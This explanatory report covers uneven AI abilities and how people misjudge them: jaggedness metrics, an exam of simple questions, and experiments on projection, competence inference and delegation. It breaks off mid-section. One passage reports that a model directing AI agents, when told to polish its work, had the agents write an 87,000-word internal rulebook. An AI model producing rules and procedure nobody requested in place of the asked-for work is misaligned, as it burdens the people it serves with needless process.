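# How Uneven AI Abilities Distort Judgments of Risk

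## What it means for AI abilities to be uneven

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can outdo nearly every person at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers call this jaggedness, or an uneven profile, meaning a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. It affects judgments of risk because people see only a few of a system's results, often the striking ones, and guess at the rest. They may decide that AI is hype after seeing a foolish mistake, or trust it with everything after seeing a brilliant result.

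Two events in November 2026 give an idea of how widely AI abilities vary. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof is correct.

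On 24 November researchers at Google published a test made up of simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes an example question in which models must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies did not give the correct answer, which is four.

The comparison is not quite fair. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how Alpöge steered Claude through months of work, while the models had to count the mugs alone and without tools. Still, a person who could contribute anything to that proof could count mugs without help.

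### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, noted in 1988 that computers did well at things people find intellectually hard, such as playing draughts, and badly at things a small child does without effort, such as seeing and moving about. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, begins its history of jaggedness with this finding, now called Moravec's paradox: high-level reasoning takes much less computation than low-level perception. Moravec argued that sight and movement feel easy because natural selection has worked on them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes people effort. Robots still do badly at everyday physical tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review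 of how AI compares with human experts, cites a success rate of 12% for robots on real household tasks.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made the pattern of AI strengths and weaknesses less regular. In 2020, OpenAI's early model GPT-3 could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which people expect computers to do well. In 2023, after an experiment with management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", which became the usual name for this unevenness. In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described "jagged intelligence", giving the example of models that solved difficult mathematics but judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9.

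The newer terms describe a kind of unevenness that is harder to predict than the one Moravec described. Moravec divided tasks into two kinds, so anyone who knew which kind a task was could guess how a machine would do. With a jagged frontier, a machine can do well at one task and badly at another that looks similar to a person. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, that a person's skill at one thing is often a guide to their skill at similar things, but an AI system's is not. Mitchell describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to school word problems, for instance that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were a bit small. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems, although the arithmetic had not changed.

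### Uneven by a human measure

Neither arithmetic nor eyesight is inherently the harder task. The ranking comes from how hard people find each one, which is why Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". People's abilities are uneven too, even when averaged over a whole population. But that average is the standard of comparison, so a machine with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth.

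A pocket calculator's abilities are far more uneven than any language model's. It multiplies ten-digit numbers without error and can do almost nothing else, but this surprises nobody because nobody expects it to do more. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about working with AI, raised the comparison in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. He replied that AI already performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some for which it had no specific training. That breadth leads people to expect more of it. Another cause, according to Mitchell's essay, is that chatbots are fluent and refer to themselves as "I", so people think of them as individual minds and assume that what they know about minds applies.

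Describing an uneven profile takes more than one number. A peak is a task where the system far exceeds people, and a valley is a task where it falls far below them. The average over all tasks can be close to the human level even when performance on no single task is. The floor is the level the system reliably meets or exceeds on every task. Anyone handing over a whole job should probably care most about the floor, since the job includes tasks that are easy for people but may be hard for the system.

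### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure the spread, which they would like developers and policymakers to track. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the average score μ of a human comparison group, and divide by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result is a z-score: the number of standard deviations by which the model stands above or below the human average. They clip this number at a limit C, for instance 3, so that a task at which machines are absurdly better than people does not swamp the rest:

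z = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all N tasks, with z̄ as their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (z − z̄)² ]

J measures only how much a system's performance relative to people varies across tasks, and it lies between 0 and C. A system that beat people by the same margin at every task would have a J of 0, as would one that lost to them by the same margin at every task.

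Their worked example uses two Google models from 2025 and two tests, AIME and ARC-AGI-1. AIME is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids.

| Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
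| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. That is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). The later model improved on both tests but gained far more on the puzzles, so its profile is more even. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average z-score of 0.49 would make it look slightly better than people, which describes neither its mathematics nor its puzzle-solving.

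With only two tasks, the example can only illustrate the arithmetic. It also compares the mathematics score with a selective group of competitors but the puzzle score with ordinary people. Comparing both with ordinary adults, most of whom would score close to zero on AIME, would presumably raise the mathematics z-score to the limit of 3. J for Gemini 2.5 Pro would then rise from 1.50 to about 2.0 without any change in the model.

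The list of tasks matters just as much. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of ten to twenty broad cognitive abilities, lists of practical skills (one European catalogue has about 14,000) and lists of the uses to which people actually put AI. A list heavy on mathematics and programming would make current systems look smooth and superhuman, but adding a few household chores would make them look uneven again. Clipping also discards information. Once a model reaches the limit on a task, further improvement on that task doesn't change J, so a very good exam result and the proof of a famous conjecture could both count as a 3. The index is useful for comparing models on a fixed list against a fixed group, but a model has no single jaggedness independent of that list and group.

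### Doing it once and doing it every time

A z-score is based on average performance, so it doesn't tell users how reliable a system is. A system that gets a question right nine times in ten is able to answer it, but not reliably. Estimates of progress depend heavily on how much reliability is required. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete half of the time. In 2025, it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Margondai and colleagues point out that the length shrinks to roughly a quarter if the AI must succeed four times in five, and to far less if it must achieve the near-perfect record that unsupervised work demands.

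Humanity's First Exam applies the same distinction to easy questions. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that keep the logic but change surface details, such as the names or the layout of a picture. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times. From the six answers, they calculated how often a single answer is right and how likely it is that four answers picked from the six are all right. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 83% for single answers but only 33% for four out of four, because just 5 of the 15 possible picks avoid the wrong answer. Multiplying the four-out-of-four scores for the four questions in a group gives the chance of sixteen right answers in sixteen tries.

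The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try but averaged 86% on the sixteen-try measure. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92%, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74%, and the weakest of the eighteen models, a small, fast one from Google, reached 19%. But even that model got at least one answer right in nearly every group, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail.

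That conclusion goes a little too far, because one right answer in sixteen, spread over four different questions, is a generous test of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors fell at random, it would get all sixteen answers right only 70% of the time. It actually did so 92% of the time, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong on almost every attempt. Asking again doesn't help with those questions, but it does help with questions that a model gets wrong only some of the time. Across all eighteen models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes failed.

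The blind spots can be very narrow. In most of the groups where a leading model made a mistake, it got only one of the four questions wrong. In one group about spatial relations, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same variant and mostly answered the other three correctly, although the human reviewers had found the logic of all four consistent.

An original question stayed in the exam only if at least three out of four human raters solved it, which typically took them about a minute. Individual raters, working with pen and paper, got 91% of the originals right. Twelve of the eighteen models did better than that across the exam on a single try, so even on this exam the strong models no longer score below people on average. Nobody tested people over sixteen attempts, so there is no human floor to compare with the 86%.

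The models still differ from people in where they make errors. Among the candidate questions, raters did worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and best on vision (84%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models. Raters and models answered partly different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Raters had trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures.

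About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning before answering did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, from high to low, its sixteen-try score fell by 42 points on mathematics and by 3 on vision. This fits Moravec's observation that perception is harder to automate than reasoning.

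None of these figures is an error rate for everyday use. The researchers began by collecting AI blunders that had spread on social media, and they kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it at least once. One of their criteria was "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd beside the model's other achievements. Most of the eighteen models came out after the collection was complete, so the questions did not target them directly, but the exam still concentrates on known weak spots. The results show that these weaknesses exist and roughly where they are.

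### How the gaps have changed

Mollick (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release on a very different sort of task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. From a single instruction, the model turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, apparently without a published guide. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, if a team of his MBA students had produced it.

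Mollick thinks the remaining unevenness has to do with taste and judgment and is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (confident falsehoods). He asked the model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. The first version was accurate but dull, a fifteen-week course website with tests. The next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out every fault, though each then took only minutes to fix. He says he doesn't know whether this reflects a weakness in the system, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

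A related weakness is failing to stop at the right point. According to a Chinese report, 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), Mollick tested Fable 5.2 by having it direct a team of AI agents, which built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. When he then told it to stop building and polish what it had, the agents set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

Mollick's verdict on simple errors is hard to reconcile with the miscounted mugs, since Fable 5.2 was among the models that took the exam. But the two kinds of evidence are very different. Mollick ran a few long projects, mostly in text and code, where the system could check its own work and Mollick saw the finished product. The exam used short questions, many of them about pictures, selected because models fail them. Simple errors probably still occur, but rarely enough that a heavy user stops noticing them.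 The newer gaps, such as a joyless website, are harder to measure than a miscount because there is no right answer to compare them with.

### Why training produces an uneven profile

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. After each wrong guess, the training process slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more probable next time. The model therefore becomes good at whatever is common in its training data, which is not necessarily what people find easy.

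*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this unevenness in a case small enough to inspect. In the 15 puzzle, the player slides fifteen numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid with one empty square. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards, all produced by the same solving program. The model solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards, which it could not have memorised because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to move a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

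The model failed on easy boards because its training boards were shuffled at random. Only about one random board in three million is within twenty moves of the solution, so the million training examples most likely included none. A child shows the opposite pattern, learning the puzzle on easy boards and struggling as they get harder.

Commercial models learn from far more varied material, and a toy puzzle cannot settle how they work. But some of their errors fit the same account. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the altered detail, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. A model would be expected to make this mistake if its training data included the original riddle many times and never the altered one.

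Later stages of training may make a model's strongest abilities stand out more. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeeded, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the results. Morris and colleagues suggest that such methods may increase jaggedness by pushing a model towards specific goals, though they offer no measurements. Their suggestion fits the profile Mollick describes, which is strong in code but uncertain in taste, something nobody can check automatically.

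Researchers disagree about how long the unevenness will last. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that these models generalise far worse than people do, and that the problem is fundamental. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to endure, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system could end it by learning whatever it lacks. Specific weaknesses can shrink quickly. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the sixteen-try score on Humanity's First Exam rose from 50% to 74%. Kelly and colleagues expect the standard to rise as well, until people count hard mathematics and programming among the basic things a model should never get wrong.

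## How people infer ability from a single success or failure

Competence inference means using observed performance on some tasks to judge ability on others. For example, an employer who sees a job applicant fail to add two small numbers is unlikely to trust that applicant with a tax return. People can hardly avoid making such inferences, since nobody has time to test a colleague on everything. With other people, the inferences usually work, because someone who can do a harder task such as solving equations can almost always do a simpler one such as adding.

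Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what happens when people reason about AI in the same way. Their paper, *Human Learning about AI*, combines a model of how people judge ability with an assumption about which tasks people expect to be hard for a machine.

### The ability model

The ability model describes how an observer judges an agent (a person or machine) within one domain, such as school mathematics. The agent has a single level of ability, θ. The observer knows each task's difficulty, δ, but not θ. The agent's chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

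A further condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property, concerns how much each result reveals. Take a strong agent and a weak one. Both succeed less often as tasks get harder, but the weak agent's success rate shrinks faster in proportion, so a success on a hard task is better evidence of strength than a success on an easy task. With failures, the easy tasks reveal more. Even strong agents often fail hard tasks, but they hardly ever fail easy ones, so an easy failure is strong evidence of weakness. In symbols, if θ′ is the higher ability and θ the lower, both of these ratios increase with δ:

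p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ) and (1 − p(θ′, δ)) / (1 − p(θ, δ))

Test designers rely on the same ideas. In item response theory, the statistics behind most modern standardised tests, the simplest formula for the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and it meets all of these conditions. It lets an examiner estimate a pupil's ability from a few dozen questions.

Treating ability as a single number is simple, but it requires the strong assumption that agents rank in the same order on every task. A machine that beats people at hard mathematics, for example, would also have to beat them at easy mathematics. This assumption fails when a machine's abilities are uneven.

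### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent passes 70% and 10%. The agent then fails an easy task. Strong agents do this 5% of the time and weak agents 30% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the agent is strong falls from 0.50 to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.14

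A failure on a hard task would have lowered the probability that the agent is strong only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) = 0.31, because strong agents fail 40% of hard tasks and weak agents fail 90%. A success on a hard task would have raised it to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 0.86.

Now suppose that tasks people find easy and tasks people find hard are equally difficult for the agent. A strong agent passes 85% of both kinds, and a weak agent passes 55% of both. The probability that the agent is strong is then 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25 after a failure on either kind of task, and 0.61 after a success.

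| What the observer sees | Probability of "strong" if human difficulty matters | Probability of "strong" if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Failure on a hard task | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success on an easy task | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Success on a hard task | 0.86 | 0.61 |

A failure still counts against the agent when human difficulty is irrelevant, but an easy failure counts no more than a hard one.

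The mistake grows when the observer predicts how the agent will do on other tasks. If human difficulty is irrelevant to the agent but the observer believes it matters, an observer who sees the agent fail an easy task will expect it to pass 17% of hard tasks, when the correct forecast is about 63%. An observer who sees it pass a hard task will expect it to pass 91% of easy tasks, when the correct forecast is 73%. Whether observers trust the agent too little or too much therefore depends on which result they happened to see. Both do the arithmetic correctly but start from a false belief about difficulty.

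### Human projection

Applying the ability model to an AI system would cause less trouble if people knew which tasks the system finds hard. They seldom do, so they fall back on what people find hard. This is human projection: assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write it as a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = λ · human difficulty + (1 − λ) · actual AI difficulty

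The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 0, a person correctly perceives how hard each task is for the machine, and at 1, the person assumes each task is as hard for the machine as it is for humans.

They also show how a reasonable person could end up with a λ above 0. Someone who wonders how hard a task is for AI has a rough impression, which is right on average but has an error variance of σₛ². The person also has a starting assumption centred on human difficulty, with variance σₕ². Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives

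λ = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₕ²)

If the impression is poor, σₛ² is large and λ is close to 1. A newcomer to AI should therefore rely heavily on human difficulty, much more than someone who knows a system well should.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans would poorly predict AI performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for pupils from fourth grade to the end of high school. Adults recruited through the online platform Prolific attempted the problems, and Dreyfuss and Raux measured each problem's difficulty by the share of them who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 then attempted each problem once.

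ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people. Its errors were almost unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. People solved about 95% of the easiest tenth of the problems and 21% of the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT solved around four in five at every level of difficulty.

In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 others predicted a randomly chosen person's. Neither group was told about the other's task. Each participant saw ten problems covering the full range of difficulty, tried to solve them, and estimated the chance that ChatGPT (or the person) had answered correctly. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate estimates.

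For every extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimated chance of success by 0.65 points when predicting a person and by 0.32 points when predicting ChatGPT. The correct decrease was 1 point for people, because difficulty was defined as the percentage of people who failed, and close to 0 for ChatGPT. Participants' average estimate for ChatGPT, 80%, was almost exactly right, but they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

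The estimates barely predicted ChatGPT's results on single problems. They accounted for 0.2% of the variation, compared with 39% for estimates about people. Part of that gap arises because ChatGPT's result on each problem was a single right or wrong answer, which is harder to predict than the average result of forty people. But ChatGPT's errors were also unrelated to how hard people found the problems, so estimates based on human difficulty were unlikely to predict them well.

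### After a single result

Another part of the experiment tested how much one result changes people's minds. Participants estimated the chance that the agent had solved one of the hardest problems. They then saw the agent's answer to a different problem, marked right or wrong, and estimated the chance again. This second problem was either very easy or very hard for people.

The estimates moved as the ability model predicts. In Dreyfuss and Raux's regression results, a success on a hard problem raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. The corresponding figures for a human agent were about 16 and 11 points.

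The larger effect, for successes, has another possible explanation, which Dreyfuss and Raux raise themselves. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so a hard success may have impressed them simply because the two problems were alike. Similarity can't explain the result for failures, because an easy failure resembles a hard problem less than a hard failure does, yet it lowered participants' predictions more. The failures are therefore a cleaner test of whether people infer competence, but the effect there was small, and a 2026 experiment found no extra penalty for easy errors.

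### Why the model predicts all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux modelled a firm that can watch its AI system's results for as long as it likes, to examine whether experience would correct a wrong first impression. The firm has two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard, and assigns each kind to people or to AI. It knows how good people are. It judges the AI system by a single level of ability and fully projects human difficulty onto it (λ = 1).

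In the model, a decision can last only if it is the best one given what the firm believes, and if that belief fits the decision's results as closely as the firm's picture of the world allows. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The belief need not be true, only the best available to someone who thinks in terms of a single ability and how hard tasks are for humans.

Suppose that people solve 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while AI solves 66% of both. Suppose also that the firm starts with the best policy, which is to use AI only for the hard tasks. It sees AI solve 66% of these tasks where people solve 23%, and concludes that AI has more ability than people. In the ability model, a more able agent is better at everything, so the firm now expects AI to beat people on the easy tasks too, and assigns it those as well.

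AI then solves only 66% of the easy tasks, fewer than the firm expected. Because the firm has a single estimate of AI's ability, it can only lower that estimate. With the simple formula from item response theory, and equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the best-fitting estimate depends only on the sum of the two success rates. This sum is 66 + 66 = 132 for AI and 78 + 23 = 101 for people. AI still looks more able, so the firm keeps using it for both kinds of task. If AI's total had been below 101, the firm would have stopped using it and seen no further results that could change its mind.

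Dreyfuss and Raux prove this more generally. Using AI for only one kind of task is never stable for a firm that projects completely, even when it is the most profitable policy. Using no AI can always be stable. Using AI for everything is stable when the AI's pair of success rates lies above a certain downward-sloping line through the human pair. In the example, the two rates add up to 101 along that line.

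In another version of the model, AI improves over time, and projection leads the firm to trust it too little at first and too much later. The firm ignores the system when it would already be useful for one kind of task, then adopts it for every task at once, including those that people still do better.

Oddly, the firm in this example never notices that its own results contradict its estimate of AI's ability. The estimate that fits best implies that AI solves about 90% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones. In the firm's results, AI solves 66% of both, yet no amount of further evidence changes the firm's view. Anyone who kept a separate tally for each kind of task would notice the discrepancy.

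### Sixty decisions

Most people do notice, judging by an experiment that Dreyfuss and Raux built around those same success rates. They gave 117 participants 60 mathematics problems, 30 at grade-school level and 30 at high-school level. For each problem, the participant chose either a random person or an AI system to solve it, saw whether the choice had succeeded, and earned three cents if it had. At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind, with a larger bonus at stake.

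Half of the participants saw the AI system presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw the same system presented as a "black box" and described without human references. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that a less human-like presentation would reduce projection, and predicted that fewer people would hand everything to AI as a result.

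In the Morgan group, 34% chose AI for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best policy was to use AI only for the hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group chose.

These figures support the claim about presentation better than they support the theorem. A majority in both groups chose the mixed policy that a complete projector could never settle on. The theorem describes an extreme case, and at most a third of the Morgan group behaved that way.

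The participants' stated beliefs also suggest a simpler reason for handing everything over. At the start, the Morgan group expected the AI system to solve 89% of the easy problems and 79% of the hard ones. By the end, their average estimates were 71% and 70%, nearly equal and both close to the true 66%. But they estimated that people solved 72% of the easy problems, when the true rate was 78%. They therefore saw Morgan and a random person as about equally good at easy problems, and would have had little reason to split the work between them.

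In an earlier run with 309 participants, the black-box presentation also reduced full adoption, but the best policy did not become more popular. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people, so they labelled the sets by school level in the second, smaller run. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI system, which could itself have discouraged full adoption. Adjusting for those expectations still left a gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups.

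### Errors that no person would make

Outside a test, people seldom know how difficult a task is, but they can still see whether a person might have made the same error. Dreyfuss and Raux studied such errors with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, the parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asks and displays its answer. People have checked all the answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question.

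Some of these mismatches look much stranger than others. Dewey answered one question about the best car seat by explaining where in the car to install the seat, and answered almost the same question by discussing brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a distracted person might have given the one about installation.

Dreyfuss and Raux picked five such pairs from about 2,200 real exchanges. In each pair, two parents had asked the same thing in different words and received answers that other parents rated as equally useless. However, one answer misunderstood the question in a way that a reasonable human would be more likely to. The median ratings of that likelihood were low even for these milder errors, ranging from 13% to 24.5%, compared with 0.5% to 12% for the stranger ones.

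The experiment's 905 participants were all parents, expecting a child, or hoping to have one. Each read three good answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. Half of the participants saw the milder errors, and the rest saw the stranger ones. After the first useless answer, those who had seen a strange error put Dewey's success rate about 14 points lower than those who had seen a mild one. Over both useless answers, the drop in estimated performance was 80% larger with strange errors, and the drop in trust was 75% larger.

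Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, or a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the milder errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. Those percentages represent only about fifteen and six people, so the difference in link choice is much more reliable than the difference in later use.

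Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people trusted Dewey less because its errors were strange, even though most of its answers are very useful. The experiment clearly shows that strangeness affects trust, but it is less clear that the participants were wrong to let it. Dewey's overall accuracy is high, but for all a parent knows, a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might be worse than one that confuses buying with installing. Settling this would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those that make stranger errors also make more errors. The errors in each pair were also imperfectly matched in usefulness. The milder error had a slightly higher average rating in all five pairs, though none of the differences was statistically significant and the analysis adjusted for them.

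### Is projection a mistake?

Dreyfuss and Raux choose not to call projection a bias, because a typical user does not know which tasks resemble a system's training data. Human performance is at least a familiar place to start. Users could instead ignore human difficulty and learn about each task separately. This avoids the systematic error, but it is slow, because users then learn nothing about one task from a success on another. Which approach works better depends on how closely task difficulty for a system matches task difficulty for humans, and this varies between systems even within mathematics.

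The belief that a chatbot struggles with the same problems as people can be a fair rule of thumb for one chatbot and a serious error about another that looks much like it. The study's supplementary data include results on the 414 problems for two other models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Bard. GPT-4 solved about 95% of them, with at most a slight tendency to do worse on problems that people found hard. Bard solved about 65%, and its success rate fell by roughly 0.3 points for each extra point of human difficulty. Participants' estimates for ChatGPT fell by 0.32 points, which would have been about right for Bard, though the estimates themselves would have been too high at every level of difficulty.

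In other cases, predicting models' results from human difficulty is worse than guessing. On Humanity's First Exam, it would put the categories in roughly the reverse of their actual order.

It is also unclear how strongly people project. The slope for ChatGPT was only half the slope for people. Participants may have projected only partly, with a λ well below 1, but Dreyfuss and Raux favour the explanation that participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. An agent with high ability has a high chance of solving any given problem, so difficulty matters less. To check this, they looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people and found a slope of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. But this group was only about two dozen participants, selected for giving high estimates, and people who give high estimates for everything will have a shallow slope whatever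 they believe about difficulty. The result fits Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation but doesn't rule out partial projection.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and GPT-4 already solved nearly all of these problems, so the same test would show little about a current model. The way people form beliefs has presumably changed more slowly, but only 24% of the December 2023 participants had ever used AI. If λ depends on how well people know a system, as the formula implies, regular users should by now project less. The experiments don't test this. They also stay within mathematics and parenting advice, so they don't show how far people generalize a result from one subject to another.

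### Projecting preferences

People project human preferences onto AI systems, as well as human ideas of difficulty. When an AI system makes choices on a user's behalf, such as how much to invest or give away, there is often no correct answer, and the user has to guess what the system will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tests whether people overestimate how closely these choices match human ones.

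In January 2025, researchers asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions for real money, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling the stake and how many tokens to give to a stranger. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user in the same situations. They could read the exact instructions the chatbot had received, and they earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

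In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what the participants themselves had chosen on average than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also followed individual tastes. People who gave more away expected the chatbot to give more away, although the chatbot knew nothing about them. He and colleagues call the general tendency anthropomorphic projection and the personal one self-projection, and represent both in a single formula:

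predicted AI choice = ρ · own choice + (1 − ρ) · average human choice + r · AI bias

The AI bias is the gap between the AI system's actual choice and the average human choice. A person with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A higher ρ means more self-projection, and a lower r means the person overlooks more of the bias. The data showed both self-projection and a tendency to overlook the bias.

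Both kinds make people too willing to delegate, and the formula implies that improving an AI system can leave its user worse off. Suppose the right choice varies from case to case around a known average, with a variance of 1, and the loss from a wrong choice is the square of the error. A user who always chooses the average has an expected loss of 1. An AI system follows each case perfectly except that it always overshoots by 2.1, so it loses 4.41. The user sees only half of the bias (r = 0.5), expects the system to lose 1.05² = 1.10, and keeps the decision. Then the developer reduces the overshoot to 1.9. The user now expects a loss of 0.90 and delegates, unless investigating the case personally would take effort worth less than that. The actual loss from delegating is 3.61. This result is theoretical, because the experiment measured predictions, not delegation.

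Participants used generative AI on about two days a week on average. Those with more experience did not project their own tastes much less, or predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately, than those with less experience. This suggests that using AI does little to reduce projection, at least when users get no feedback on their predictions.

Later in 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of the chatbot's. Self-projection was about as strong as before, but the predictions were far more accurate. Self-projection misleads people about AI but does little harm when they predict one another, because guesses that cluster around the average human choice are close to correct for other people.

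## Generalising from one task to another, and when that is justified

Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments generalised from one mathematics problem to another, or from one parenting question to another. Chatbot users often have to generalise between less similar tasks, for instance when they guess from a good meeting summary how well the chatbot will reply to an angry client. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured such guesses. They call the rule behind them the human generalization function, which describes how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief about its answer to another.

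The function b(x | f) gives a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person sees the model's answer to a different question, x′, the belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The function describes how people actually update, whether or not they are right to. The ability model, in which a machine has a single level of skill, is one guess at the function's form.

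### How a better model can do worse in use

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. If t(x, f) is 1 when model f answers question x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the model's benchmark score is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f)

where p(x) is the weight of each question. The weights are the same for every model. In everyday use, people choose the questions, and they choose them partly by what they think the model can do. Performance in use is therefore

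Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)

where the weights h(x | f) depend on the model.

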